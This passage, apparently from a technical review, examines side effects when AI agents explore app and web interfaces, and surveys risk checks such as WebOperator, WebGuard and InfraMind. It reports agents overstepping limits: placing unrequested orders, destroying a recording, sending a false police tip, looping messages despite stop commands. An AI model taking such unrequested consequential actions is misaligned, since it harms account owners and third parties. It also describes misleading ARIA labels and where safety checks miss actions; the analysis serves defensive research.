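Treating presses as independent is a simplification. In the mail app, pressing "Send" has an effect only if the agent has already chosen a recipient. Creating a project can expose new buttons that make further changes, while a rule against repeating controls should reduce the number of new changes as the session goes on. The expected number of changes is still n × p if p is the average over all presses, because averages add even when events depend on each other. The probability of at least one change, however, can differ from what the formula predicts. If changes come in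 clusters, more sessions than predicted will make no changes, and the other sessions will make more.

### What researchers have counted

No published study appears to have counted the leftovers from an exploration phase, so p has no measured value. The available research measures related things instead.

*Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* came closest to the right conditions. Its agents explored a private copy of GitLab, a website where programmers store code and track their work, and changes persisted throughout each run. The researchers prompted their own explorer to favor composite tasks, such as submitting a registration form, over single clicks. They also instructed it to include an action for an icon or button even if it did not know what that action would do.

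As guardrails, the researchers redirected external links and file uploads to a harmless page, and disabled logging out in the two levels where the agent started signed in. But they scored the agents on how many functions they found and tried, and did not report how many projects, users or settings the agents left behind. With access to the page structure, their explorer tried about 30 new kinds of function per 100 steps, or roughly 600 in a run of 2,000. Comparing GitLab's database before and after each run would have shown how many of these had a lasting effect.

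Zhang, Schoop and colleagues report rates for ordinary tasks rather than exploration. Their annotators rated samples from two existing collections of recorded phone tasks, and judged 7.80% of the AndroidControl tasks and 1.86% of the MoTIF tasks to have at least moderate impact. These ratings apply to whole tasks rather than single presses, and they measure whether people would want to confirm an action or do it themselves, not whether the action changed persistent state.

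The low rates partly reflect what the collections contain. Annotators classed 61.8% of the AndroidControl tasks and 73.0% of the MoTIF tasks as browsing and searching. When the researchers asked volunteers to look for consequential actions, the share with at least moderate impact rose to 73.2%. The share for an explorer that tries to cover every function is probably between these extremes, but the data do not show where.

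Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, studied what goes wrong when people give such agents ordinary tasks. They screened 1,850 Reddit posts, kept 221 for analysis and interviewed 14 people who had used agents. The tasks included ordering food, booking tickets, shopping and scheduling messages. None of the findings concerns an exploration phase, although several describe changes that an exploring agent could also cause:

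- One user reported that an agent had ordered two items without notifying them.
- An agent clicked a control that stopped a long screen recording, and the user lost all the footage.
- Agents ordered too much when the user had not specified a quantity, and entered invalid data such as "example" when they did not have the user's address.
- An agent stuck in an error loop created new communications every day, despite commands to stop.
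- Platforms imposed rate limits that prevented agents from finishing their tasks.

The study shows that such things happen but not how often. The researchers' search terms included "mistake" and "fault", and people who had no problems have little reason to post. Some of the material also describes fears rather than events. For example, one Reddit user worried that an agent might delete everything on a computer but did not report that one had.

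Leftover changes are probably harder to detect after exploration than in these cases. Someone who asks an agent to order lunch expects an order and has a reason to check it. If an agent places an order while exploring, the owner isn't expecting one and may not learn of it until the food arrives.

### How leftovers mislead the agent

Leftovers can also mislead the agent. The app document describes the screens as the agent saw them while exploring, but its later actions may have changed those screens. In the mail example, the newest message was at the top of the inbox in step 1. If the agent wrote this down, the note was wrong from step 3 onward. If the owner later asks for a reply to the latest message, the agent may answer one from years ago.

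A summary of unread mail would leave out Priya's message, because the agent opened and archived it while learning what the controls do. Even an accurate app document would not help, since the agent could understand the unread marker perfectly and still give the owner an incomplete summary. Every later task in the account also starts with the unintended changes left by the exploration.

*Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* gives some evidence of how much early changes affect later screens. In its hardest setting, the GitLab copy contained no users or projects, and the agent started signed out. With access to the page structure, the researchers' explorer found 76% as many functions as people had found on average in an hour with a fully populated copy. A breadth-first search that only followed links reached 6%. The researchers attribute the explorer's advantage to its ability to complete multistep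 actions, such as creating users or projects, that make more functions available.

In a different setting, the explorer ran three times with only screenshots and an account that had no projects. One run tried three times to create a project, failed each time, and did no better than simple baseline methods. The other two runs each created a project within the first 250 actions and then found far more. Creating a project helps coverage, but many of the screens a successful explorer describes may exist only because of the project it made. If someone deletes that project before real work starts, the agent's notes will describe pages that are no longer there.

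Even a cosmetic change can make a familiar page register as new. Switching GitLab's color theme changes the code near the top of every page. *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* points out that an earlier measure of exploration would therefore count each page as new under each theme, rewarding an agent for changing themes often. An agent that recognizes pages in a similar way could fail to match a familiar page to its notes after changing the theme.

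The agent may also be wrong about what it has changed. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source applications that let AI agents operate screens. In 119 of these failures, the software behaved wrongly without any signal that would have stopped it. In one case, an agent typed a greeting in WhatsApp and tried to press the send button, but its own status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

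Shao and colleagues note that the opposite error can also happen: a misdirected click can submit the wrong form, and an outdated screenshot can lead to a repeated transaction. These failures come from ordinary tasks, and the researchers looked for them deliberately, so 119 out of 335 is not an error rate per action. But an exploring agent relies on the same kind of software to observe and click. After a failure like the one in WhatsApp, it might record a message that was never sent. It might also have no record of a form that a misdirected click submitted.

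### Carried-over state in benchmarks

Researchers who test agents face the same problem, because changes from one task can affect the score on the next. For WebArena, a widely used benchmark, researchers host their own websites modeled on real ones. In the official setup, all tasks on a website share one copy of it, according to *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026). If an agent submits a code change in GitLab during one task, the change will still be there for every later task on that site.

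Some training methods make these side effects worse because they run the same task several times in parallel and compare the attempts. If the attempts share a website, one agent may find that another has already created the record it was about to create. The comparison then partly reflects which agent created it first.

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) told users to reset WebArena's websites before evaluating each new agent. This prevents one agent's changes from affecting the next agent's score, but changes made during one task can still affect later tasks in the same evaluation. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) resets each of its 20 applications to a prepared starting state before every task.

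Only some tasks need an isolated copy of the website. *WEBSERV* (2025), which introduces a system for running many such copies, tests it on WebArena's shopping, content management and GitLab tasks because these change data on the server. It leaves out the map and Wikipedia tasks because they only read data. Exploration may be harder to classify in advance, since the agent has no fixed task from which to tell whether it will change anything.

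It is unclear how many benchmark results are unreliable because earlier tasks left changes behind. Models performed better on WEBSERV's version of the websites than on standard WebArena, but its developers attribute the improvement to how their system presents pages and actions to the model. The improvement therefore cannot be used to estimate the effect of shared state. A direct test would run the same tasks in several orders, with and without a reset before each task, and compare the success rates.

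Isolation also has drawbacks. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* reports that its reproduction of WEBSERV's setup was fragile. Training on WebArena cost about twice as much as training on ScienceWorld, another test environment, and the researchers left out some additional training runs as a result. They could still return to a known starting state, which the owner of the mail account in the example can't do unless someone saved a copy before step 1.

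## What an agent can learn without changing anything

The mail app's settings page names the automatic reply feature and shows whether it is on. The agent could have learned this by reading the page, without switching the feature on.

An agent can use several sources for this read-only inspection, from the text already on the screen to the app's source code. They differ in how much they reveal, how much effort they take to use and how easily they mislead.

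### Visible text and icons

The current screen is the easiest source of information, since the agent has to take a screenshot at each step anyway and reading it requires almost no extra work. The agent can tell what a red "Delete account" button does without pressing it, and a folder called "Trash" suggests that the owner can recover deleted items.

Icons are less reliable because apps use the same picture for different functions. A star may save an item, rate it or mark it as important. Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose agents on Tableau and on MiniWord, a text editor they built with an unusual layout and vivid icons so that memorized conventions would help little. The agents often misinterpreted controls, and none averaged more than 6% task completion in either program. The tasks were also difficult in other ways, so misread icons may explain only some of the failures.

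The elements around an icon can help an agent work out what the icon does. *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* (2026) describes a method that improves labels for screen reader users. If an icon's only label is "button", the method looks at neighboring elements and may describe the icon as "Open shopping cart". An exploring agent can reason in the same way, but the result is still a guess. If the agent records the guess as a fact in the app document, it may later act on it without checking.

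### The accessibility tree and page structure

The accessibility tree gives names that do not appear on the screen, each control's role, and often its state, such as whether a box is checked or a menu is open. On the web, the page structure also includes link addresses and the contents of some closed menus. An agent can read all of this without moving the pointer.

Many names are missing, however. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined 49,822 captured screens from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks. They counted an element as needing a description if it showed no text of its own and was either an image or something the user could operate. Only 57% of these elements had a description. The average screen had about 29 such elements, of which 12 or 13 lacked a description.

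| Type of element in AndroidControl | Share with a description, among those that need one |
|---|---|
| Buttons | 72% |
| Images | 58% |
| Input controls, such as text fields and switches | 27% |
| Tappable graphics without text | 63% |

The last row overlaps with the others and is the most relevant to an agent facing an unlabeled icon. The figures for images are probably too pessimistic, because the tree does not distinguish decorative pictures from meaningful ones. An agent can also often identify a switch from the text beside it, which the count does not include. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted the hint text inside input fields as a name, coverage of input controls rose only to 31%.

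Agents that explore an app may encounter worse labels than agents doing ordinary tasks. In the recorded tasks, 70% of the tappable graphics without text that people touched had descriptions, compared with about 61% of those they didn't touch on the same screens. An agent that tries every control will press many that these people had no reason to touch.

A description may also be useless. About 2% of those in AndroidControl only named the type of control, repeated an internal identifier or consisted of a single character or number. An internal identifier doesn't help someone listening to a screen reader, but an agent could learn a good deal from one like "btn_archive". *A11yLTLNav* (2026), which studies obstacles for screen-reader users, describes names that are accurate but insufficient, such as a consent banner named only "dialog" and a "read more" link among twenty others.

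Websites have similar problems. Evinced's *The heart of the problem with LLMs* cites a February 2026 scan of the top million home pages by WebAIM, an accessibility organization, which found detectable accessibility failures on 95.9% of them. Some of these failures, such as pale text on a white background, do not affect the accessibility tree. Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents* recommends checking a page with Lighthouse, an auditing tool. Developers could also run it before deciding how much an agent should rely on a site's labels.

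Some controls barely appear in the tree. *Tactile* (2026) reports that custom-built parts of an interface may show up as one large container with nothing useful inside. An agent can fall back on recognizing text in the image, but this fails on controls that have only an icon. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) found that web agents ignored some visual content on a copy of a news site until the researchers added text, roles or descriptions. An agent that relies on the tree may therefore finish exploring a screen without noticing a control that a person would see.

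The tree can also be too large. *Tactile* notes that an application may expose thousands of elements, many of them decorative, outdated or off the screen. A shortened list gives the model less to process but can leave out a control that matters later.

### When the label is wrong

A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one, because the agent has no obvious reason to investigate. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) reports tests by the web firm MERJ in which two buttons had deliberately misleading ARIA labels. ARIA is a standard that web developers use to describe controls to screen readers, and an ARIA label replaces a button's visible text in the accessibility tree. One agent, asked to save a document, clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs.

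The consistency suggests that this agent relied on the hidden label over the word on the button. If it did the same during exploration, it could write a false entry in the app document. For example, if a developer had swapped the hidden labels of "Archive" and "Delete", the agent would misidentify both buttons from inspection, and it might delete a note during a later task while following its own instructions.

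The test does not show how often this happens on real websites, since MERJ created the error on purpose. Zecchini also warns that results apply to particular versions, and that an agent might pass a test today that it failed in December 2025. The analysis by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich does not show how often it happens either, because their keyword rule cannot detect a fluent but wrong description.

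Wrong labels may become more common if website owners start writing them for agents. Manic (2026), in *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site & It's Breaking*, quotes OpenAI's guidance that its ChatGPT Atlas browser uses ARIA labels and roles to interpret pages. Roselli (2025), in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, expects marketers to respond by stuffing labels with search terms, and has already seen some do so. An agent can avoid some errors by comparing the label with the visible text and treating any conflict as a reason not to press.

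### Hovering

Some apps display a label, called a tooltip, when the pointer hovers over a control. In the notes app, hovering over the box with the arrow might bring up the word "Archive". On a website, the tooltip's text is often in the page structure, so the agent can read it without moving the pointer.

Hovering can also reveal which parts of the screen are clickable. Chaimalas, Vyšniauskas and Brostow (2025), in *Explorer*, describe a method that needs only screenshots and control of the pointer:

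1. The system takes a screenshot, moves the pointer to a new position and takes another.
2. If the two images differ, it treats the position as part of a clickable element.
3. If several positions produce the same difference, it groups them as one element.

The method is slow because the interface needs time to react at each position. A screen of 1280 by 720 pixels has 921,600 positions, and checking all of them at half a second each would take more than five days. Chaimalas and colleagues therefore check a coarse grid first and use a rule to fill in the gaps. With a spacing of 20 pixels, the grid has 2,304 positions and takes about 19 minutes to check. An agent that already knows where the controls are can hover over only those.

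A change in color shows that a control responds to the pointer, but not what the control does. Some interfaces, including most touchscreens, do not react to hovering at all. Some Android apps display a tooltip after a long press, but in others a long press selects an item or starts dragging it. *Build agent-friendly websites*, from web.dev, lists complex hover effects among the features that cause trouble for agents, even on computers. For example, a menu that opens on hover may close while the agent is moving the pointer toward it.

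### Menus, settings and links

Opening a menu reveals commands that are not on the main screen, usually with written names. By convention, three dots after a command, as in "Export…", mean the program will ask for more information before acting. A grayed-out command is one that needs something first, such as a selected photo. A settings page shows current values, and an agent that records them before changing anything lets the owner restore them.

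The agent has to press something to open a menu, and it may not know beforehand that a menu will appear. The accessibility tree sometimes marks a button as one that opens a menu. Without that mark, a button with a menu-like icon could run a command instead. On a settings page, the agent also has to avoid pressing a switch just to see more details.

An agent can learn more by following links, because each new page has its own labels, menus and links. It can record the buttons on a hundred pages this way without pressing any of them. Each page takes time and another call to the model, so the order in which the agent visits them matters. But following a link can sometimes change things. It may sign the user out, confirm a subscription or, on a badly built site, delete data.

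### Help pages, app packages and source code

In-app help can explain consequences that a button's label leaves out, such as whether deleting a folder also deletes its contents. But a help page may describe an older version of the app or a paid plan the owner does not have. Help sections can also use up an agent's entire budget. In *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, a depth-first search that followed links reached GitLab's large help section early and got stuck there.

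An agent can also learn about an app by reading its installation package. On Android, the package contains the manifest, the compiled code and usually the text of the app's dialogs. An agent that finds a line such as "Delete this note for everyone?" could infer that a button affects other people, even if the dialog has never appeared on the screen. Reading a package changes nothing in the owner's account, but it takes specialized tools, and license terms may restrict taking the code apart. Developers often scramble the names in compiled code, and a package can include functions that the company has switched off.

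Source code is more informative if it is available. An agent can trace a button to the request it sends and may find that "Archive" also notifies everyone who shares the note. For most online services, however, the public can get only the code that runs in the browser or on the phone, not the code that runs on the server. GitLab is an exception because much of its server code is public. Even when server code is public, a company may run a modified version or add a rule that sends email whenever a record changes.

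### When looking leaves a trace

Read-only inspection is a matter of degree, because an app can make a lasting change in response to almost any kind of inspection. Hovering over a video may start a preview, and hovering over a link makes some sites load the linked page. Scripts may also record the pointer's movements. If these count as side effects, very few ways of exploring a live website are completely read-only.

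Definitions also vary with a researcher's purpose. Chaimalas and colleagues count hovering and playing an on-screen video as events that don't change an interface's state. This definition works for deciding whether two screenshots show the same screen, but it leaves out effects on the account, such as a new entry in the viewing history.

An agent can often get the same information in a less intrusive way. The details in the table vary by app.

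| Way of looking | What it may change | Less intrusive choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering over a video | A preview starts and may count as a view | Read the label in the page structure |
| Opening an unread message | The unread marker disappears, and the sender may get a receipt | Open a message the owner has already read |
| Opening the notifications menu | The app marks notifications as seen | Explore it when there are no new ones |
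| Opening a shared document | Colleagues see that the owner is viewing it | Open a document that nobody else can access |
| Visiting someone's profile | Some networks tell that person who visited | Visit the owner's own profile |
| Opening an article on a site with a monthly limit | One free article is gone | Open a page that does not count toward the limit |

An agent can learn how an app's screens work by opening only items that opening won't change, such as messages already marked as read, which usually have the same buttons as unread ones. But it has to recognize the risk before it opens anything, which is harder in an app where it does not yet know what an unread marker looks like. A developer can help by preparing a few harmless items for it to open.

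### How far following links gets

*Toward Autonomous UI Exploration* provides the best available evidence on how much an agent can learn by inspection, although its benchmark was designed to measure exploration in general. One of the explorers it tested on three copies of GitLab was a breadth-first search that only followed links it collected from the page structure.

The benchmark counts the distinct functions that an explorer sees. It treats buttons, input fields and drop-down lists as functions unless they are disabled, and groups those that look and behave alike. It groups links by the pattern of their addresses, so links to two different projects count once. Two "Home" buttons that look different may count twice. The score is

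score = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ F_T| / H

where Fₜ is the set of functions present at step t, T is the number of steps, and H is the average number of functions that three people found in an hour. The union means that seeing a function again adds nothing. For explorers with access to the page structure, H is 2,382. The table shows the scores after 2,000 actions.

| Explorer | Copy with existing projects | Signed in, no projects | Fresh copy, signed out |
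|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search through links | 89.5% | 30.5% | 5.8% |
| Depth-first search through links | 15.7% | 21.3% | 2.4% |
| Random actions | 44.1% | 17.4% | 3.7% |
| The researchers' own explorer, which could create users and projects | 80.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% |

In the copy with existing projects, the breadth-first search found 2,132 functions, slightly fewer than the 2,196 found by the least experienced of the three people. It tried about 336 of the functions it found and saw the other roughly 1,800 without using them.

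The search did much worse without projects, because the links to project pages disappeared along with the projects. The researchers' explorer, which could create a project, found about two and a half times as many functions as the search. The gap is even larger in the fresh copy, but partly because a search that only follows links cannot register a user to get past the sign-in page. The middle column is therefore the better test of how missing data affects inspection.

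All three columns use the same value of H, which comes from people exploring the copy with existing projects. Many of the functions missing from the copy that scored 30.5% did not yet exist there, so the score does not mean that the search overlooked 70% of what it could have read. More time would probably not have helped much, because the search's average across the three copies rose only from 38.6% after 1,000 actions to 41.9% after 2,000.

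Following links only approximates read-only exploration. The search did not hover or open menus that work through buttons, so a careful inspector might have found more. But the benchmark gives credit for everything in the page structure, including hidden controls, many of which an agent relying on screenshots would miss. Visiting a page can also change something.

The scores come from single runs on one website, so small differences mean little. The drop from 89.5% to 30.5% is too large to dismiss as noise, but its size may be specific to GitLab, where most pages have their own address and many links lead to them. A phone app may have few links, so an agent would have to move between screens with buttons and tabs, which are harder than links to tell apart from commands.

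The results support inspection as a first step in an account that already holds data, but give little support for relying on it in an empty one. This is a problem for disposable accounts, which usually start empty. An owner's everyday account has plenty to inspect, but a mistaken press there can do more harm.

An agent can also score high without understanding what it saw, because the benchmark gives full credit for a button that the agent misread or never considered. An agent that studied the help pages might learn what fifty buttons do and barely raise its score, because those pages contain few new controls. One could test understanding by having the agent predict what each button does and comparing its predictions with the results.

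### What remains hidden until someone acts

A control's label describes what the developer intended it to do, but pressing it may have a different result. *Tactile* notes that some actions listed in accessibility data do not reliably change anything. Even when an "Archive" button works, its label may not make clear, for example, whether the note also disappears for colleagues. If the help pages and code don't make this clear either, someone has to archive a note and look at the result.

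An agent also cannot see the server's checks before triggering them. A website may show a "Delete project" button to a user who lacks permission, then refuse the request. An empty discount field does not show which codes the shop will accept, and a registration form does not show which usernames are taken. If the agent records only field names, its notes will omit the rules most likely to stop it during a real task.

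Some screens require data. In a photo editor with no photo open, most commands are grayed out and their dialogs can't be opened. Before exploration begins, Liu and colleagues' planner looks at a screenshot and decides whether the application needs an example file and, if so, whether the agent should create a simple one or use one a person has provided. Adding the file changes very little, since it can be a throwaway copy on a test machine. But in an online service, the equivalent may be a project or a customer record that other people can see.

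Multi-step processes are the hardest to inspect. A travel site may show its payment page only after the agent has chosen a flight and entered a passenger's name. The agent can stop before it presses "Pay", but by then the site may already have saved the name and held a seat for a few minutes. The next day, the owner may get an email about an unfinished booking.

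## Predicting which controls will change something

After reading a screen, an agent can sort the controls into safe, risky and unknown before deciding what to press. It presses safe controls freely, inspects unknown ones further, and either skips risky ones, postpones them or asks a person. In the mail app, the sort menu is safe, "Send" is risky, and the box with an arrow is unknown until the agent finds a label for it.

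An agent can predict the probability that pressing a control will make a lasting change, then compare it with two thresholds. It classifies the control as safe if the probability is below the lower threshold, risky if it is above the higher one, and unknown if it is in between. Most existing systems leave out the unknown group. They give each control a yes-or-no verdict or a risk level, so a blind guess can look the same as a well-founded one.

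### WebOperator's two checks

WebOperator, which Dihan and colleagues released in December 2025, carries out tasks on websites and tries several routes to the same goal. It checks each action once before carrying it out and once afterwards. The check before the action works as follows:

1. If nobody is signed in, every action passes.
2. A click on anything other than a button passes, including a click on a link.
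3. A button passes if its label suggests navigation or a passing effect, such as "Back", "Search", "Refresh" or "Export".
4. A button also passes if it opens a pop-up or is disabled.
5. The check flags every other button, as well as pressing Enter after typing, because Enter often submits a form.

WebOperator tries safe actions first and postpones flagged ones rather than banning them. If its list of candidates grows too long, it keeps only the flagged action expected to make the most progress.

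After an action, WebOperator reads the HTTP requests the browser sent. It treats GET requests as harmless and POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests as signs of a lasting change. If it finds such a change, it drops all earlier pages from its plan and starts a new search from the current page.

The first check is easy to run because it needs no knowledge of the website, but each rule has exceptions. The check flags the box with an arrow if a developer built it as a button without a label, but not if they built it as a link. The rule about signing in doesn't cover public forms. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions not to log in when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so WebOperator's first check would probably have allowed the tip. The second check might have detected the submission, but only after the police website had received it.

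Dihan and colleagues found that the second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first, so nearly two thirds of the warnings were false alarms, if the traffic is a reliable guide. They accept this because a more precise check would take more computation.

Dihan and colleagues do not report how many lasting changes the first check missed. Counting the unflagged actions that sent a POST request would give a partial answer, but it would miss any change that both checks overlook. A better test would compare the website's database before and after each action, which is possible on WebArena. They acknowledge that the checks may fail on complex or unconventional controls. They rely on their backtracking method as a backup, but it protects the agent's search and cannot restore a deleted note.

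The checks were also meant to help the agent finish its tasks. On 155 WebArena tasks, the success rate stayed at 51.6% when the agent began handling lasting changes. A new policy for ordering actions, which includes the postponement, raised it to 58.7%. The policy also changed when the agent stops, so postponement may explain only part of the gain. Unlike an agent with a task, an explorer can postpone pressing a risky button forever and still finish its session.

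### What HTTP methods reveal

WebOperator's second check relies on RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard (RFC Editor, 2022), which classes some request methods, including GET, as "safe". As *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) restates the definition, a client using a safe method neither requests nor expects a change to the state of the resource it contacts. According to thoughtbot, developers of automated programs can use this distinction to decide which requests their software can reasonably make.

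A server can still delete a record in response to a GET request, as many people learned in 2005 from Google's Web Accelerator. The program loaded linked pages in advance so that they would open faster. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, warned that it also loaded links inside password-protected applications, where it could in effect click every "delete this" link. It bypassed the confirmation prompts that developers had added with JavaScript.

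According to a news report on the mailing list Information Security News, a few users of the software company 37signals' web applications Basecamp and Backpack complained that accounts had disappeared. The company traced the problem to Web Accelerator, which was following links that performed critical functions, and began blocking the program.

Developers disagreed about who was at fault. Under the HTTP standard of the time, GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve data. Willison first argued that this wording permits exceptions and that a delete link behind a login was an acceptable one. He changed his mind after readers pointed out that a malicious page could use a signed-in visitor's session to trigger such links. This security risk gives developers a reason to avoid them whether or not automated programs visit the site. But exploring agents also encounter internal tools and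 hastily written apps, whose developers may never have considered the problem.

A delete link of this kind would get past both of WebOperator's checks because it is not a button and sends a GET request. A second check adds little protection when it misses the same cases as the first. An agent that clicks the link may see a confirmation prompt, but it may skip the prompt, as Web Accelerator did, if it collects addresses from the page structure and opens them directly, as the breadth-first search on GitLab did.

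The opposite error occurs when a website uses POST for a harmless search. Reschke and colleagues explain that developers often do this when a query is too long to fit reliably in an address. For example, an agent might search a feed for "foo" with either of these requests:

```
GET  /feed?q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published

POST /feed
     q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published
```

Both requests retrieve the same ten posts, but WebOperator's second check would count only the POST request as a lasting change. Nobody can tell that this request is harmless without knowing how the particular server handles it. In June 2026, Reschke and colleagues' specification added a method called QUERY, which can carry a long query and is explicitly defined as safe. A traffic check could add QUERY to its list of harmless methods, but that would help only on sites that use QUERY.

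Some POST requests are also unrelated to the agent's click. *When POST Becomes GET* (2026), a study of websites that accept one HTTP method in place of another, collected POST requests that pages sent in the background while loading. If a page sends such a request just after a click, a traffic check may wrongly attribute it to the click. The 37% figure could therefore be too high, since some of the "confirmed" changes may have been searches or background requests.

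Other changes, such as a new cookie or a setting saved on the device, may produce no request. To find them, an agent would have to compare the stored data before and after the action.

### Blocking the request

Checking traffic after an action cannot prevent its side effects. *ClawBench* (2026), which tests agents on live websites, intercepts requests before they reach the server. A person first performs each task and identifies the final request that would commit it, such as the one that places an order. When the agent later triggers a matching request, the system records its contents and blocks it. All other traffic goes through, so the agent uses the real website until the last step.

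This works because the researchers know the task in advance. They describe the protection as limited to that task and exclude cases where blocking one request isn't enough, such as uncontrolled changes to account settings. An explorer has no assigned task, so there is no known final request to block. Its developer could block every method except GET and QUERY, but a delete link that sends a GET request would still work, and many searches would fail, showing the agent error messages instead of results.

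The crawler in *When POST Becomes GET* uses a cruder filter. It avoids clickable controls outside forms if their text suggests a destructive or state-changing action, and it discards captured requests with such words in their addresses. A word list is easy to write and inspect, but it misses icons without text, and an English list won't help in a Korean app.

### Classifiers trained on labeled actions

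Software can also learn the signs of risk from examples. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions on 193 websites and had trained annotators assign each to one of three levels:

- SAFE actions have only trivial effects and change nothing lasting, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
- LOW-risk actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as logging out or adding an item to a cart.
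- HIGH-risk actions have significant or irreversible consequences, or may affect other people. Examples are sending an email, posting a review and deleting an account.

The risk levels reflect both whether an action changes anything and whether the change matters. An explorer's developer can use them to decide which actions to allow, such as LOW-risk actions in a test account but only SAFE ones in someone's everyday account.

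Zheng and colleagues then trained small models to predict the level from a screenshot with a box around the control. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, before and after training.

| Test actions | HIGH-risk actions recognized before training | After training | Overall accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 495 new actions on websites used in training | 20.2% | 83.2% | 86.7% |
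| 650 actions on new websites of familiar kinds | 21.1% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| 143 actions on rarely visited websites | 14.0% | 86.0% | 84.6% |
| 1,669 actions on social and entertainment websites, kinds absent from training | 22.3% | 66.8% | 75.2% |

Training helped everywhere, but the trained model still failed to recognize a third of HIGH-risk actions on unfamiliar kinds of websites. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 5% miss rate intolerable for financial transactions and legal commitments.

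Large general-purpose models did worse than the trained model on most of these measures. On the unfamiliar kinds of websites, GPT-4o-mini recognized 66.3% of HIGH-risk actions in one of two input formats, nearly matching the trained model, but its overall accuracy there was 45.9%. A model can catch many dangerous actions by overrating risk in general, but it will then misjudge harmless ones. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, which are much weaker than current ones, so these scores probably understate what a model without task-specific training can do now.

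The trained models also gave false alarms in the middle of long procedures. For example, a model might rate a step in a passport application as HIGH-risk although nothing takes effect until the applicant presses "Submit". A model also made this mistake with a "Checkout" button that did not place an order. An explorer that avoided the button because of this rating would never reach the delivery options and payment page behind it.

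### InfraMind's blacklist

*InfraMind* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores data center management software, where one wrong press can shut down or remove a server. Before exploration, someone prepares a blacklist of images of dangerous controls. On each screen, the agent uses an image-similarity model to compare every control it detects with these images, and excludes any that resemble them. Exploration also runs in a virtual machine with snapshots.

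If the agent is about to use a control whose image matches one in a database of sensitive components, a dialog also asks the operator to approve or reject the action. Separately, a language model reviews the instruction or planned steps and alerts the user if they seem harmful. Image matching can flag a power button regardless of the plan, while the language model may flag an ordinary "Apply" button because it would apply a dangerous setting.

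The evidence for these safeguards is a single case. When someone told the agent to delete a server, it asked for confirmation, while another agent, UI-TARS, went ahead with the deletion. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the blacklist missed a dangerous control or excluded a harmless one. Their success rates, such as 83.3% on one data center program, measure completed tasks and provide little evidence about safety.

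Matching controls by appearance is unreliable because the same trash icon may delete a server on one screen and clear a search filter on another. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a check that classifies a cropped image of the click target along with the agent's stated reason for clicking. Its remaining image errors are concentrated on toolbar icons and other inconspicuous controls. The check also cannot assess the body of an email or a plan whose steps are harmless individually but dangerous together.

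### Predicting the result before pressing

A risk label gives an agent little information about what a control does. Some newer systems use a *world model*, which predicts the result of a proposed action from the current screen. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies this to phones. It first screens the user's instruction for malicious intent, then forecasts the consequence of each proposed action and the resulting state of the app. It blocks the action if the forecast looks dangerous.

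In *SafePred* (2026), the model analyzes the current interface, predicts immediate changes such as a saved file, and then considers longer-term effects, including whether the action could be undone. It is instructed to use common patterns, for example that clicking a menu usually opens a list.

A model can predict the next screen correctly and still miss that the control also emails a colleague. It is more likely to predict such effects if the prompt also asks about saved data and other people. The agent could also request several forecasts for the same icon. If one predicts that the note will move to the archive and another that it will be permanently deleted, the control belongs in the unknown group.

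Other systems from 2026 address particular weaknesses of earlier checks:

| System | What it adds | Difficulty during exploration |
|---|---|---|
| *MobileGrail* (2026) | Separates preparatory steps from the action that commits them | An app may save a draft during the preparatory steps |
| *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) | Considers selected options and saved settings, and can change them before the action | Changing a saved setting is itself a lasting change |
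| *OSGuard* (2026) | Explains why it blocked an action and lets the agent propose up to two alternatives | Almost any control is relevant to an instruction to explore everything |

To avoid false alarms like the one caused by the passport form, MobileGrail counts filling in such a form as safe. The system may intervene during the last preparatory steps, and must intervene by the time the agent reaches the committing action. An explorer that drew the same distinction could open a new email, learn how every field works and stop before pressing "Send".

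*Before Acting, Change the State* addresses how the same button can have different consequences. On a registration form, for example, "Continue" may also subscribe the user to a newsletter if a box is ticked, which a check of the button alone would miss. The paper's system looks for such conditions on the page and tries to remove the unwanted consequence before the agent presses the button, in this case by unticking the box.

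These systems mostly judge an action against what the user asked for. MobileGrail, for instance, defines an unsafe action as one that violates the user's authorization or an applicable policy. During exploration there is no specific request to judge against, so the developer has to write the policy in advance, including whether the agent may create records and whom it may contact.

### What misses and false alarms cost

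Suppose an agent considers 2,000 controls, of which 200 would make a lasting change. The check flags 90% of those 200, and 37% of all the controls it flags would make a lasting change. The agent skips every flagged control. The 37% figure comes from WebOperator, and the other figures are assumptions.

| | Would make a lasting change | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and skipped | 180 | 306 | 486 |
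| Passed and pressed | 20 | 1,494 | 1,514 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The check prevents 180 lasting changes, but 20 still happen. The next table uses the earlier formula for n presses, where n is 200, the number of state-changing controls, and p is the miss rate. It again assumes that misses are independent.

| Miss rate | Expected lasting changes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 66 | Almost 100% |
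| 10% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 0.026% | 0.05 | 5% |

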